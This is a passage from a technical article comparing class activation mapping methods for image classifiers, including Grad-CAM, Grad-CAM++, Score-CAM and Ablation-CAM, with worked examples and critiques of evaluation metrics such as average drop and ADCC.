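Cai also objects in principle to the ReLU on the gradients. Methods that use it tend to highlight whatever is in the foreground, which makes them good at locating objects but unreliable as explanations. Cai illustrates this with a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog, mapped for the class the network considered least likely, an orchid called "yellow lady's slipper". A map for the orchid should not highlight the animals. The earlier example of the fur and cat-face channels shows how it can do so once the ReLU has removed the evidence against a class.

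Cai's method, ShapleyCAM, does use second derivatives, which requires one extra backward pass. It barely changed the results. On ResNet-50, the average drop was 13.85%, compared with 13.84% for Grad-CAM, and a composite score out of 100 rose from 78.64 to 78.77. In a network with GAP, the class score is linear in the last feature maps, so ShapleyCAM's second-order information comes entirely from the softmax term in Cai's score. Second-order information about the network itself would have to come from an earlier layer with smooth functions after it.

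### Photographs with several instances

None of these measurements separates photographs with several dogs from photographs with one. Chattopadhyay and colleagues designed the α's for photographs with several, and a benefit limited to those could disappear in an average over a whole dataset. Their own evidence on this point is a set of selected pictures comparing Grad-CAM++ with plain Grad-CAM, which can't show whether the α's or the ReLU brought the missing dogs back.

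A direct test would be to take photographs with several annotated boxes of one class, make maps with and without the α's, and count the boxes that contain a bright region. There is some reason to expect little difference, because the α's depend on the product of a derivative and a feature map's total, not on the number of objects in the picture, and in VGG-16 that product is usually too small to matter. But the ratios between the two methods varied considerably between photographs, and Lerma and Lucas don't report whether the photographs where the α's helped most had anything in common.

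## How does Score-CAM weight channels without gradients?

To weight a channel, Score-CAM turns the channel's feature map into a mask, applies the mask to the image so that only the regions where the channel is active stay visible, and runs the masked image through the network. The higher the resulting class score, the larger the channel's weight. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Score-CAM* and describe it as the first CAM method to work without gradients.

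### The case against gradients

Wang and colleagues object to gradients for two reasons, one of which is saturation. A gradient measures the effect of a slight change. If the network already has more evidence than it can use, a slight change has no effect, so the gradient is zero even for the features that produced the score.

Suppose a network computes its "dog" score as min(1, a + b), where a and b are its responses to two dogs. (ReLUs can produce this cap, because for positive x, min(1, x) equals ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).) If both responses are 1, their sum is 2, so a small change in either one leaves the score at 1. Both derivatives are therefore zero and Grad-CAM shows neither dog, even though the score would be 0 without them.

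This can happen in VGG-16, at earlier layers of any network, and whenever someone backpropagates from the class probability, which can hardly rise once it reaches 0.99. It can't happen to the class score at the last convolutional layer of a GAP network, because the derivative there is the same for every image.

The other complaint is false confidence, Wang and colleagues' term for when a channel with a large weight adds little to the score. In their example, Grad-CAM gave three channels weights of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021. When they masked the photograph with each channel's feature map and ran it through the network again, the channel with the largest weight raised the score less than channels with smaller weights.

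A mismatch like this can occur even when the gradient is correct, because a Grad-CAM weight measures the effect per unit of activation, while the masking test measures the effect of everything in the region. In the earlier GAP network with two dogs, raising the small dog's linear-layer weight from 2 to 3 gives its channel the larger weight, but that channel contributes only 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 to the score, against 2.0 for the large dog's channel. This looks like false confidence, even though Grad-CAM's weights match the ones the network uses.

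### The algorithm

To make a Score-CAM map for one class:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps of the last convolutional layer.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation.
3. Rescale it to run from 0 to 1, by subtracting its minimum and dividing by the difference between its maximum and minimum.
4. Multiply the image by this mask, pixel by pixel.
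5. Run the masked image through the network and record the score for the class.
6. Apply softmax to the recorded scores, across channels, to get weights that add up to 1.
7. Add up the original feature maps, each multiplied by its weight. Apply ReLU, rescale the result and enlarge it.

Write X for the image, U for the enlargement, and ∘ for multiplication pixel by pixel. Then the mask, the test score and the weight are

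$$H^k=\frac{U(A^k)-\min U(A^k)}{\max U(A^k)-\min U(A^k)},\qquad s_k=S^c(X\circ H^k),\qquad w_k=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

The two-dog network shows the effect of this, if we assume that blacking out a region sets every channel there to zero. This assumption favors the method, which would do worse on a real network.

| Channel | Score of the masked image | Weight | Value on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
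| 1 (large dog) | 2.0 | 0.77 | 3.06 |
| 2 (small dog) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| 3 (grass) | −0.5 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

CAM and Grad-CAM showed the two dogs equally bright, but Score-CAM makes the small dog 22% as bright as the large one. The small dog fills fewer cells, so the photograph scores lower when only that dog is visible. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attributed this dependence on footprint to Grad-CAM, but in this network Score-CAM shows it and Grad-CAM does not.

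### Why one of two dogs can be enough

The argument that Score-CAM gives better coverage depends on networks whose score doesn't grow in proportion to how much of the dogs is visible. In the capped network, an image with one dog masked out still scores min(1, 1 + 0) = 1, the same as the whole photograph. Each dog's channel therefore gets the highest possible test score, and Score-CAM shows both dogs where Grad-CAM showed neither.

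Class probabilities behave in a similar way in any network. Suppose "dog" has a class score of 10 with both dogs visible and 8 with only one, and the only other class with a non-negligible probability scores 5 in both cases. The probability of "dog" is 99.3% with both dogs and still 95.3% with one.

As with Grad-CAM++, the benefit depends on the dogs activating different channels. If they activate the same channels, each mask shows both dogs, and a faint dog stays faint.

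Li, Li and colleagues (2022) compared the methods on VGG-16 in *FD-CAM*. In a photograph of odometers, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ missed one on the right. The researchers judged Score-CAM better at showing several targets but found that it also highlighted less relevant areas. They chose these pictures as illustrations, so they support the mechanism but don't show how often it helps.

### What the softmax over channels does

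Wang and colleagues define a channel's contribution as the increase over a baseline image's score. Softmax removes the baseline. If every channel's test score has the same number b subtracted from it, then

$$\frac{e^{s_k-b}}{\sum_m e^{s_m-b}}=\frac{e^{-b}\,e^{s_k}}{e^{-b}\sum_m e^{s_m}}=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

TorchCAM, a library of these methods, runs the unmasked photograph through the network and subtracts its score from each test score before applying the softmax (*Source code for torchcam.methods.activation*, Fernandez, 2020). The subtraction doesn't change the map.

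Without the softmax, the choice of baseline would matter a great deal. *Cluster-CAM* (Feng, Ji and colleagues, 2023) gives Score-CAM's weight as the plain difference between the two scores and adds that the baseline can be the photograph itself. In the two-dog network, whose full score is 2.0, that would give weights of 0, −1.5 and −2.5. No cell of the map would be positive, so the ReLU would make the whole map dark. A blank image with a score of 0 would be a better baseline, because the weights would be 2.0, 0.5 and −0.5 and the grass would correctly count against the class.

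Softmax removes that sign because exponentials are always positive. Every channel therefore gets a positive weight, even those that lower the class score, so the final ReLU usually has no effect, as in Grad-CAM++.

This can make the map for one class highlight an object of another class. The earlier GAP network computes its "dog" score with a weight of 2 on a fur channel and −3 on a cat-face channel. In an image where a dog and a cat each fill one cell of a 16-cell grid, the fur channel is 3 on both animals and the cat-face channel is 3 on the cat. The fur mask leaves both animals visible, for a score of (6 + 6 − 9)/16 ≈ 0.19. The cat-face mask leaves only the cat, for a score of (6 − 9)/16 ≈ −0.19. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.59 and 0.41. The "dog" map is then 3 × 0.59 = 1.8 at the dog's cell and 3 × 0.59 + 3 × 0.41 = 3.0 at the cat's.

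So the "dog" map is brightest on the cat. In this example, Grad-CAM showed only the dog, and Grad-CAM++ showed both animals equally. A real network has hundreds of channels and a wider range of test scores, which would usually make the cat-face channel's weight much smaller, though it could never be negative.

### Class scores or class probabilities?

Wang and colleagues' paper is ambiguous about which number goes into the softmax in step 6, and the choice can change the map completely. Their algorithm applies a softmax across channels, but they also recommend using values after softmax rather than raw ones, and those values could be class probabilities.

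Suppose the "dog" class scores for three masked images are 12, 8 and 4, and the exponentials of the other classes' scores add up to $e^8$ for each image. The probabilities of "dog" are then 0.98, 0.50 and 0.02.

| Method of weighting | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over the class scores | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.0003 |
| Softmax over the probabilities | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
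| Probabilities themselves, divided by their sum | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

With class scores, one channel gets nearly all the weight, because the ratio of two weights is the exponential of the difference between their test scores. A lead of 4 makes one weight about 55 times the other. The map may then show only the few channels whose masks scored highest, and a second dog in the image can disappear because its mask scored slightly lower.

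When the channel scores are probabilities, the softmax weights hardly differ. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so their exponentials lie between 1 and e, and one channel can get at most e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of another. A channel whose mask makes the network certain of "dog" therefore gets less than three times the weight of one whose mask hides the dog completely. Over 512 channels, the result is close to the unweighted sum of the feature maps, which is the same for every class.

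The third row avoids both extremes because it drops the softmax over channels and uses each probability as a weight. Its weights still cannot be negative.

Published implementations compute the channel weights differently. TorchCAM applies softmax to differences in class scores. The pytorch-grad-cam library applies softmax to whatever its target function returns, which is the class score if the classifier outputs raw scores and the probability if it ends in softmax. InterpretDL uses the class probability of each masked image.

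Another variation appears in the tf-keras-vis library, where the user amirro1 found that every channel got a weight of 1, although the scores of the masked images varied. The bug report, *scorecam seems to be weighting all feature maps equally* (2024), traces this to a line that applies softmax to each image's outputs. If the user's model had a single output, that would explain the equal weights, because the softmax of a single number is always 1.

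Models with many classes would have a milder form of the problem. The tf-keras-vis page *tf_keras_vis.scorecam.Scorecam* recommends replacing a model's final softmax with a linear output for every method except Score-CAM. If a model keeps its softmax, the line that amirro1 quotes would apply a second softmax to its output, and with 1,000 classes the weights would again stay within about a factor of e of each other.

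These differences may help explain a weakness that Li and colleagues noticed. In a photograph for which VGG-16 gave "dog" a probability of 97.12% and "cat" 0.68%, Grad-CAM distinguished the two classes better than Score-CAM did. They explain that when a class has a low score, masking may barely change that score, so the weights carry little information about the class. This explanation fits probabilities better than class scores, because a class score can change by several points while the class's probability stays below 1%.

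### What the mask tests

A Score-CAM weight describes the region of the photograph where a channel is active more than the channel itself, because the rescaling in step 3 removes a feature map's strength and leaves only its shape. A channel that peaks at 0.02 and one that peaks at 20 produce the same mask if they are active in the same places, so they get the same weight.

The harm to the map is limited, because step 7 uses the original feature maps, where a faint channel adds little whatever its weight. But besides losing a channel's strength, the masks don't show whether it raises or lowers the class score. If one channel raises the "dog" score, another lowers it, and both are active on the same patch, their masks are identical, so they get identical weights, as they would in any test that used only the masked photographs.

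Li and colleagues describe an earlier method, RISE, that makes this focus on regions explicit. It covers the photograph with random masks, records the score for each, and adds up the masks weighted by their scores. Score-CAM uses masks whose shapes come from the network instead, so it needs fewer of them, but it can only test regions that some channel outlines.

Subtracting the minimum can also exaggerate small differences. If a feature map varies only between 9.0 and 9.5, its mask still runs from 0 to 1 and hides part of the image completely, although the channel responded almost equally everywhere. Most feature maps contain zeros after a ReLU, so this matters mainly at layers without a ReLU.

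A channel with the same value in every cell has a range of zero, so it cannot be scaled by dividing by its range. An older version of pytorch-grad-cam computed 0/0 in this case. The invalid result would enter the softmax sum and make every other weight invalid too, so a single all-zero channel could ruin the map. InterpretDL leaves such channels unscaled.

The masked images are also unlike anything in the training set. In a masked photo of a dog, for example, part of the dog fades into a flat background, and the image has half its contrast where the mask is 0.5. The background is usually a uniform grey or brown instead of black, because most programs subtract the training images' average colour before masking, so pixels multiplied by zero take on that average colour.

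The network never learned how to score a masked picture. In Karjauv's spider photograph, the plain cover itself seems to have changed some predictions. Score-CAM's soft masks avoid a cover's sharp edges, and every channel's image is distorted to some degree, so the ranking of the channels may still hold. But a mask that keeps only a small area hides nearly the whole scene, while one that keeps a large area leaves the photograph almost intact. This unequal distortion again puts channels with small footprints at a disadvantage.

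### Running cost

Score-CAM runs one forward pass to produce the feature maps, then one more for each channel, which adds 512 passes per image for VGG-16 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. Explaining ResNet-50's predictions on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 102 million passes.

Fernandez published timings in *TorchCAM* (2020) for ResNet-18, which has 512 channels in its last layer. Score-CAM took 305 milliseconds per image on a GPU, about 82 times as long as Grad-CAM's 3.7 milliseconds. On a CPU, it took about 6.8 seconds, nearly 170 times as long as Grad-CAM's 41 milliseconds. These ratios are below 512 partly because the program runs masked images in batches. ResNet-50 has four times as many channels, and each pass takes roughly twice the computation, so a Score-CAM map might take two or three seconds on the same GPU and about a minute on the CPU.

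Feng and colleagues measured a factor of about 60 between the two methods. Their Score-CAM needed only 256 passes, which matches the number of channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, one of the two networks they used.

After Score-CAM has made a map for one class, maps for other classes take little extra computation. The masks don't depend on the class, and each forward pass gives the scores of all classes, so a program that stores the scores can make a map for "cat" after "dog" without running the network again. Grad-CAM needs another backward pass for each class.

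Pham also points out that programs that run finished models, such as ONNX and OpenVINO, may not offer the backpropagation needed to compute gradients. Score-CAM can still work in these programs if they give access to the feature maps.

Some later versions of Score-CAM need even more forward passes. SS-CAM adds random noise to each mask and averages the scores over several noisy copies. Fernandez's code uses 35 copies by default, or 17,920 passes for VGG-16. The noise has a standard deviation of 2, although the mask only runs from 0 to 1. IS-CAM averages over ten copies with a progressively stronger mask. In Fernandez's code the strengths accumulate, so the last copy multiplies the image by 5.5 times the mask, which takes it even further from a normal photograph.

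### Ablation-CAM: removing a channel instead of keeping it

Ablation-CAM, which Desai and Ramaswamy presented in the same year as Score-CAM, reverses the test. It sets one channel's feature map to zero, leaves the others as they are, and measures how far the class score falls. Feng and colleagues give the weight as

$$w_k=\frac{S^c-S^c_{-k}}{S^c}$$

where $S^c_{-k}$ is the class score without channel k. The denominator is the same for every channel, so it disappears when the software rescales the map, unless the class score is zero or negative. A negative score reverses the sign of every weight.

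This test acts on the channel itself, so two channels with the same shape can get different weights, and weights can be negative. In the two-dog network, removing the large dog's channel lowers the score from 2.0 to 0, removing the small dog's channel lowers it to 1.5, and removing the grass channel raises it to 2.5. The weights are 1.0, 0.25 and −0.25, so the ReLU correctly turns the grass dark.

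But the small dog is still only a quarter as bright as the large one. In a GAP network, removing a channel lowers the score by the channel's whole contribution, which is its linear-layer weight times its mean activation. Multiplying the feature map by that number counts the channel's activation twice, so Ablation-CAM doesn't reproduce the CAM map either.

Keeping one piece of evidence, as Score-CAM does, and removing one, as Ablation-CAM does, can lead to opposite conclusions when the evidence interacts. In the capped network, removing one dog leaves the score at 1, so Ablation-CAM, like Grad-CAM, gives neither dog any weight. Now suppose a network's score for "dog sled" is max(0, a + b − 1), where a is its response to the dogs and b its response to the sled, so that it needs both. If both responses are 1, the score is 1. Removing either one lowers the score to 0, so Ablation-CAM gives both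 full weight, but each alone scores 0 in Score-CAM's test. Score-CAM is therefore better suited to redundant evidence, such as several dogs, than to evidence that has to occur together, for which Ablation-CAM works better.

Zeroing one channel out of 512 disturbs the network much less than hiding most of the photograph. It also takes less computation, because the output of the layers before the removed channel doesn't change and only the later layers need to be rerun. Feng and colleagues found that it took less than half as long as Score-CAM for the same 256 passes. Eshghi and colleagues report that Ablation-CAM++ saves more by removing channels in groups.

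### FD-CAM and redundant channels

Li and colleagues explain that removing a single channel may have little effect, even when the network relies on the feature it detects, because other channels often respond to the same feature and stay active. FD-CAM therefore switches channels in groups. For each channel, it finds the 5% of channels with the most similar activation patterns, about 26 in VGG-16. It measures how much the score falls with the group switched off and how much of the score remains with only the group switched on, then averages the two. This combines the tests of Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM, but inside the network instead of on the photograph.

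FD-CAM then brings gradients back in, to distinguish classes better. It rescales the Grad-CAM weights and the test results to run from 0 to 1, giving $\hat\alpha_k$ and $\hat s_k$, and computes

$$w_k=\hat\alpha_k\,e^{\hat s_k}-0.5$$

Subtracting 0.5 makes negative weights possible. Li and colleagues chose this value by experiment, so a negative weight means the channel did poorly compared with the others, not necessarily that it lowers the class score.

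In an evaluation of VGG-16 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, pixels were added to each image in order of heatmap brightness, then deleted in the same order. With a good map, the class probability rises quickly as pixels are added and falls quickly as they are deleted, so a larger difference between the two results is better. The difference was 0.4240 for Grad-CAM, 0.4363 for Score-CAM, 0.4489 for Ablation-CAM and 0.4533 for FD-CAM. Ablation-CAM, which is simpler than FD-CAM and needs half as many tests, therefore achieved most of FD-CAM's improvement over Score-CAM.

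### Fewer tests and different masks

Cluster-CAM uses fewer masks than Score-CAM. Feng and colleagues group similar feature maps into a few clusters, average each cluster, and use the averages as masks. With six clusters, the method needs six masked passes and took about a twelfth of Score-CAM's time, but five times as long as Grad-CAM. On ImageNet's validation set, its average drop was 11.60%, compared with 12.21% for Score-CAM and 17.94% for Grad-CAM.

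The final map uses only two clusters, taking the one whose mask scored highest and subtracting a share of the one whose mask scored lowest. In a photograph of an elkhound and a spaniel, the best mask for "elkhound" showed both dogs and the worst showed the spaniel, so the subtraction left the elkhound. This works because ImageNet has a separate class for each breed. If the photograph showed two elkhounds, a dog whose channels fell into a cluster with a middling score would be missing from the map. Feng and colleagues also found that the maps change with the number of clusters, and that the best number varies between photographs.

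gScoreCAM keeps individual channels but tests fewer of them. It was designed for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and uses gradients to pick the most promising channels before running Score-CAM's test on those alone. Eshghi and colleagues report that this made Score-CAM about eight times faster on CLIP. A channel that saturation has hidden from the gradient never reaches the test, though, so the method gives up part of the reason for avoiding gradients.

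In *ScoreCAM++*, Mitra, Sukul and colleagues (2025) changed Score-CAM's masks without trying to reduce its computation. According to Eshghi and colleagues, they argue that rescaling to 0–1 hides the difference between important and unimportant activations, and they replace it with a gating function, preferably tanh. Tanh pushes large values towards 1 and leaves small ones almost unchanged. If it is applied directly to a feature map, values of 0.02 and 3 become 0.02 and 0.995, so a channel that peaks at 0.02 would leave the photograph nearly invisible instead of getting a full-strength mask. In their test on VGG-19, the average drop was much lower than with Score-CAM. Since little else about the method changed, this suggests that Score-CAM's performance depends heavily on how it builds its masks.

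Recipro-CAM tests positions instead of channels. As Pham describes it, the method keeps the values of all channels in one cell of the last grid, sets every other cell to zero, and runs the remaining layers. The class score becomes that cell's value on the heatmap, so the method uses no channel weights. It runs one test per cell, or 49 for ResNet-50 and 196 for VGG-16. Pham quotes Recipro-CAM's own results on ADCC, a score out of 100 that combines average drop with the map's coherence and complexity. Recipro-CAM reached 81.38, Score-CAM 78.55 and Grad-CAM 76.4. Pham's table also lists "Not reproducible" as Recipro-CAM's limitation, without explanation.

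In a network with GAP and one linear layer, the class score with only cell (i, j) left is, apart from a constant,

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

where $w_k$ is the linear layer's weight. This is the CAM value of that cell divided by Z. If it reads class scores before softmax, Recipro-CAM therefore arrives at the original CAM map by experiment, with both dogs equally bright and the grass negative. In VGG-16 it gives something new, but a cell that matters only together with its neighbours, such as one holding an ear while the next holds the muzzle, may score nothing when it is tested alone.

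## Do the published comparisons show that the newer maps are better?

In most published tests, Grad-CAM++ scores better than Grad-CAM, and Score-CAM scores better than both. But maps can also score well on the most common measures by leaving more of the image visible, and the ranking of the three methods changes with the network and the measure. Eshghi and colleagues call evaluation in this field fragmented and warn against combining scores from different protocols in one ranking.

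### The measures

Most tests of faithfulness use an explanation map, which is the image multiplied pixel by pixel by its heatmap. The image stays visible where the heatmap is bright and fades out where it is dark. The network classifies this masked image, and the tester compares its class probability with the full image's.

Suppose a network gives three photographs probabilities of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.60 for their classes. When the network is given method A's explanation maps instead of the photographs, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.81 and 0.75, and with method B's maps they are 0.48, 0.72 and 0.54. Chattopadhyay and colleagues proposed three ways to score such results.

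Average drop is the mean percentage of the probability lost, counting any rise as zero. If $p_i$ is the probability for the full image i and $o_i$ the probability for its explanation map,

$$\text{average drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;p_i-o_i)}{p_i}$$

Method A loses 50%, 10% and 0%, an average of 20%. Method B loses 40%, 20% and 10%, an average of about 23%.

Increase in confidence, also called average increase, is the share of images for which the probability rises. It is 33% for A and 0% for B. A rise from 0.600 to 0.601 would count as much as the rise from 0.60 to 0.75.

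The win rate is the share of images on which one method loses less probability than the other. A wins on the second and third photographs, so its win rate is 67%.

Insertion and deletion change the image step by step. For deletion, the tester removes pixels from brightest to dimmest in the heatmap and plots the class probability against the fraction removed. If the probability is 0.8 at the start and 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 after each quarter of the pixels, the area under the curve is 0.275. A low area is better because it means the brightest pixels mattered most. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and adds pixels in the same order, so a high area is better. Probabilities of 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 give an area of 0.6.

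These two measures depend only on the order of the pixels by heatmap value. Brightening the faint parts of a heatmap without changing that order leaves both scores unchanged but usually improves average drop.

Two other measures test localisation. Box overlap takes the heatmap's pixels above a threshold and divides the number inside the annotated box by the box's area plus the number outside it. If the box has 100 pixels and the map highlights 60 of them and 20 outside it, the overlap is 60/120 = 0.5. The energy-based pointing game measures the share of the heatmap's total brightness that falls inside the box. If the brightness adds up to 6 inside and 2 outside, the score is 75%. The older pointing game checks only whether the brightest pixel lies in the box.

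### What the two original papers report

Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared Grad-CAM++ with Grad-CAM. Wang and colleagues compared both methods with Score-CAM on VGG-16, so every row with a Score-CAM result comes from their paper.

| Test | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop, ImageNet, AlexNet (lower is better) | 82.86% | 62.75% | – |
| Average drop, ImageNet, VGG-16 | 46.56% | 36.84% | – |
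| Average drop, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 30.36% | 28.90% | – |
| Increase in confidence, ImageNet, VGG-16 (higher is better) | 13.42% | 17.05% | – |
| Increase in confidence, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 22.11% | 22.16% | – |
| Increase in confidence, VOC 2007, VGG-16 | 21.43% | 18.96% | – |
| Increase in confidence, VOC 2007, ResNet-50 | 21.99% | 19.52% | – |
| Win rate, ImageNet, VGG-16 | 29.28% | 70.72% | – |
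| Win rate, ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 39.49% | 60.51% | – |
| Box overlap, VOC 2012, threshold 0 (higher is better) | 0.33 | 0.34 | – |
| Box overlap, VOC 2012, threshold 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 | – |
| Box overlap, VOC 2012, threshold 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.28 | – |
| Raters' votes, out of 250 | 56.08 | 109.69 | – |
| Average drop, half the pixels hidden | 47.8% | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Increase in confidence, half the pixels hidden | 19.6% | 18.9% | 30.6% |
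| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.357 | 0.346 | 0.386 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| Energy-based pointing game (higher is better) | 48.1% | 49.3% | 63.7% |

The set-ups differ too much to compare figures between the two papers. Wang and colleagues drew 2,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set and hid half the pixels of each before measuring average drop, whereas Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiplied the image by the whole heatmap. Grad-CAM's average drop on VGG-16 was almost the same in both papers, but Grad-CAM++'s was 9.7 points lower than Grad-CAM's in the Grad-CAM++ paper and only 2.3 points lower in the Score-CAM paper.

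Grad-CAM++ leads Grad-CAM on ImageNet by about 20 points for AlexNet, 10 for VGG-16 and 1.5 for ResNet-50. This agrees with the earlier finding that averaging the gradient can lose information only where derivatives vary between cells, as they can in AlexNet and VGG-16, which have several fully connected layers after the last feature maps. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found an even wider gap on C3D, a video classifier that also has several such layers. Over 3,000 sports videos, the average drop was 95.26% for Grad-CAM and 59.79% for Grad-CAM++.

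They also noticed that average drop is lower for networks that classify better, and suggested using it to find networks that generalise well. If that pattern holds, average drop partly measures how well a network classifies masked images, which is another reason not to compare average drop across networks.

The VOC 2007 results are less clear. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ had a lower average drop than Grad-CAM but raised the class probability less often. It led on both measures only on AlexNet. Chattopadhyay and colleagues nevertheless describe the VOC results as more support for their method.

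Part of the difference in box overlap between Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM comes from brightness. At a threshold of zero, the two methods score nearly the same. Grad-CAM's score falls as the threshold rises because fewer of its pixels are bright relative to the map's maximum. Chattopadhyay and colleagues applied the same threshold to both methods for fairness, but a user can choose the threshold that suits each. At the best of the three thresholds for each method, Grad-CAM++ scores 0.38 and Grad-CAM scores 0.33, which is half the gap at 0.25.

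In the human study, 13 people with no background in the field saw pairs of maps for 250 images from five classes that VGG-16 recognised especially well. Grad-CAM++ received 44% of the votes, Grad-CAM received 22%, and 34% went to "same". Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM++ inspires more trust in the network. But the raters' task was to pick the map that best described the object, so a map that covered more of a dog could win even if the network had used only the dog's face.

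Chattopadhyay and colleagues also trained a small network to match a larger network's heatmaps as well as the correct labels. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, the small network's error was 6.74% with Grad-CAM++ maps, 6.86% with Grad-CAM maps and 6.78% with no maps. The difference between the two kinds of map is 12 images, which is weak evidence that either is better.

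In Wang and colleagues' tests, Score-CAM did best on all five measures. Grad-CAM++ did slightly better than Grad-CAM on average drop, deletion and the pointing game, but slightly worse on increase in confidence and insertion.

Wang and colleagues also ran a sanity check that replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. A heatmap that stayed the same would have little to do with what the network had learned. All three methods passed, because their maps changed.

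### Maps that show more of the image

A heatmap with the value 1 everywhere leaves the image unchanged, so its average drop is zero. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that adding irrelevant regions to a heatmap is unlikely to lower the class probability, so average drop doesn't penalise a map for being too large.

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, used a deliberately useless method, Fake-CAM, to demonstrate the problem. Its map is 1 everywhere except for the top-left pixel, which is 0. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, Fake-CAM's average drop was 0.15% for VGG-16 and 0.38% for ResNet-50, better than any real method. It also raised the class probability for 45.51% and 47.54% of the images, respectively. Changing one corner pixel only slightly changes the probability, but often increases it. *poster optiCAM*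 (2023) therefore adds a measure called average gain, on which Fake-CAM scores close to zero because it counts the size of a rise instead of its frequency.

Real methods differ in the same way, though less extremely. Poppi and colleagues measured each heatmap's average brightness, which they call complexity. On ResNet-50, it was 22% for Grad-CAM, 44% for Grad-CAM++ and 42% for Score-CAM. The newer methods therefore left about twice as much of the image visible, which must account for some of their advantage on average drop. Their maps are probably brighter because neither method subtracts evidence against the class.

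Chattopadhyay and colleagues anticipated this objection and compared the two methods at equal area. For each heatmap, they kept a chosen fraction of the brightest pixels at full strength, blacked out the rest, and recorded how much of the original probability remained. Grad-CAM++ retained at least as much probability as Grad-CAM at every one of the many fractions they tested.

This is a better test than average drop because it removes differences in both size and brightness. The areas aren't exactly equal if a heatmap contains many zeros, because pixels with the same value can't be ranked. Under the paper's rule, such a map can leave the whole photograph visible when a small part should be hidden. But this would help the method with more zeros, which is probably Grad-CAM, so it is unlikely to explain Grad-CAM++'s result.

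Insertion tests also show the network the same number of pixels for each method. In Wang and colleagues' test, Grad-CAM scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM++, which contradicts the equal-area result. Poppi and colleagues' scores support that result, with Grad-CAM++ ahead of Grad-CAM on all six networks they tested (53.51% to 48.48% on ResNet-50, for example). The size of the maps therefore exaggerates Grad-CAM++'s advantage but doesn't seem to account for all of it.

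### Score-CAM and the masking test

Average drop masks the image with the finished heatmap and records the class probability. Score-CAM chooses its weights with a similar test, so a good result is less surprising for Score-CAM than for Grad-CAM.

Score-CAM tests each channel's mask separately, whereas average drop tests the combined heatmap, which could do worse than its parts. Opti-CAM, the method on the 2023 poster, removes this difference by adjusting the channel weights to maximise the score of the image masked with the combined map. Its good results on average drop therefore show mainly that the optimisation worked.

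Fake-CAM shows that average drop is not a good measure of faithfulness. If it were, a method could fairly aim at it directly. A network can also respond oddly to masked images, and a method that selects masks by their scores may pick the masks that cause this.

The overlap between Score-CAM and the test cannot explain all of Score-CAM's results. Score-CAM led by 14 points in the energy-based pointing game, which doesn't run masked images through the network. The deletion test is also less similar to Score-CAM, because it removes the map's bright regions from the photograph, while Score-CAM keeps them. Score-CAM's lead was smaller on that test, at 0.077 against 0.082 for Grad-CAM++ (lower is better).

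### No separate results for several instances

Chattopadhyay and colleagues (Grad-CAM++) and Wang and colleagues (Score-CAM) both claim an advantage on photographs with several objects of the same class, but neither paper reports a score for those photographs alone. Both rely on selected pictures instead. In Wang and colleagues' pictures, Grad-CAM tends to highlight one object while Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM highlight them all, and Score-CAM's maps look more focused.

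Wang and colleagues' pointing game excluded the cases that would have tested this claim. They used 500 ImageNet photographs in which the object filled no more than half the image, and kept only those with a single bounding box for the target class. A map that highlighted only one of two dogs could not lose points for missing the other, because no photograph had a second dog annotated.

The VOC 2012 test included photographs with several boxes, but it added the boxes' areas together. If a large dog has a box of 900 pixels and a small dog has one of 100, a map that covers only the large dog's box has an overlap of 900/1,000 = 0.90. A map that covers both boxes and 200 pixels of grass scores lower, at 1,000/1,200 ≈ 0.83, even though the first map misses a dog.

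The energy-based pointing game would rank the two maps in the same order on this photograph. The first map would score 100% because all its brightness lies inside a box, and the second would score 83% if its highlighted pixels were equally bright.

Average drop is hardly more sensitive to a missing dog. In the earlier softmax example, a map that completely hid one of the two dogs would have a drop of only 4%. If the network needs only one dog to be confident, a low average drop doesn't show that the map covers both.

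Later evaluation papers don't report separate results for photographs with several instances. Poppi and colleagues averaged over all of ImageNet's validation images, and Domeniconi and colleagues don't separate out these photographs either. The claim that Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM cover more instances is therefore still supported only by the weighting arguments and example pictures.

### Where the rankings hold and where they reverse

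Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score, ADCC, to stop large maps from winning. It has three parts:

- Average drop, as before.
- Complexity, the heatmap's average brightness, for which lower is better.
- Coherency, which compares the heatmap with a second one made from its own explanation map. It is the correlation between the two, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

ADCC is the harmonic mean, a kind of average that is low if any part is low:

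$$\text{ADCC}=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{coherency}}+\dfrac{1}{1-\text{complexity}}+\dfrac{1}{1-\text{average drop}}}$$

For Score-CAM on ResNet-50, the coherency was 0.981, the complexity 0.421 and the average drop 0.086, which gives an ADCC of 0.781. Fake-CAM's complexity is almost 1, so its ADCC is close to zero. These are the results for the real methods, in percent:

| Network | Average drop: Grad-CAM | Average drop: Grad-CAM++ | Average drop: Score-CAM | ADCC: Grad-CAM | ADCC: Grad-CAM++ | ADCC: Score-CAM |
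|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.42 | 32.88 | 26.13 | 53.52 | 75.65 | 81.66 |
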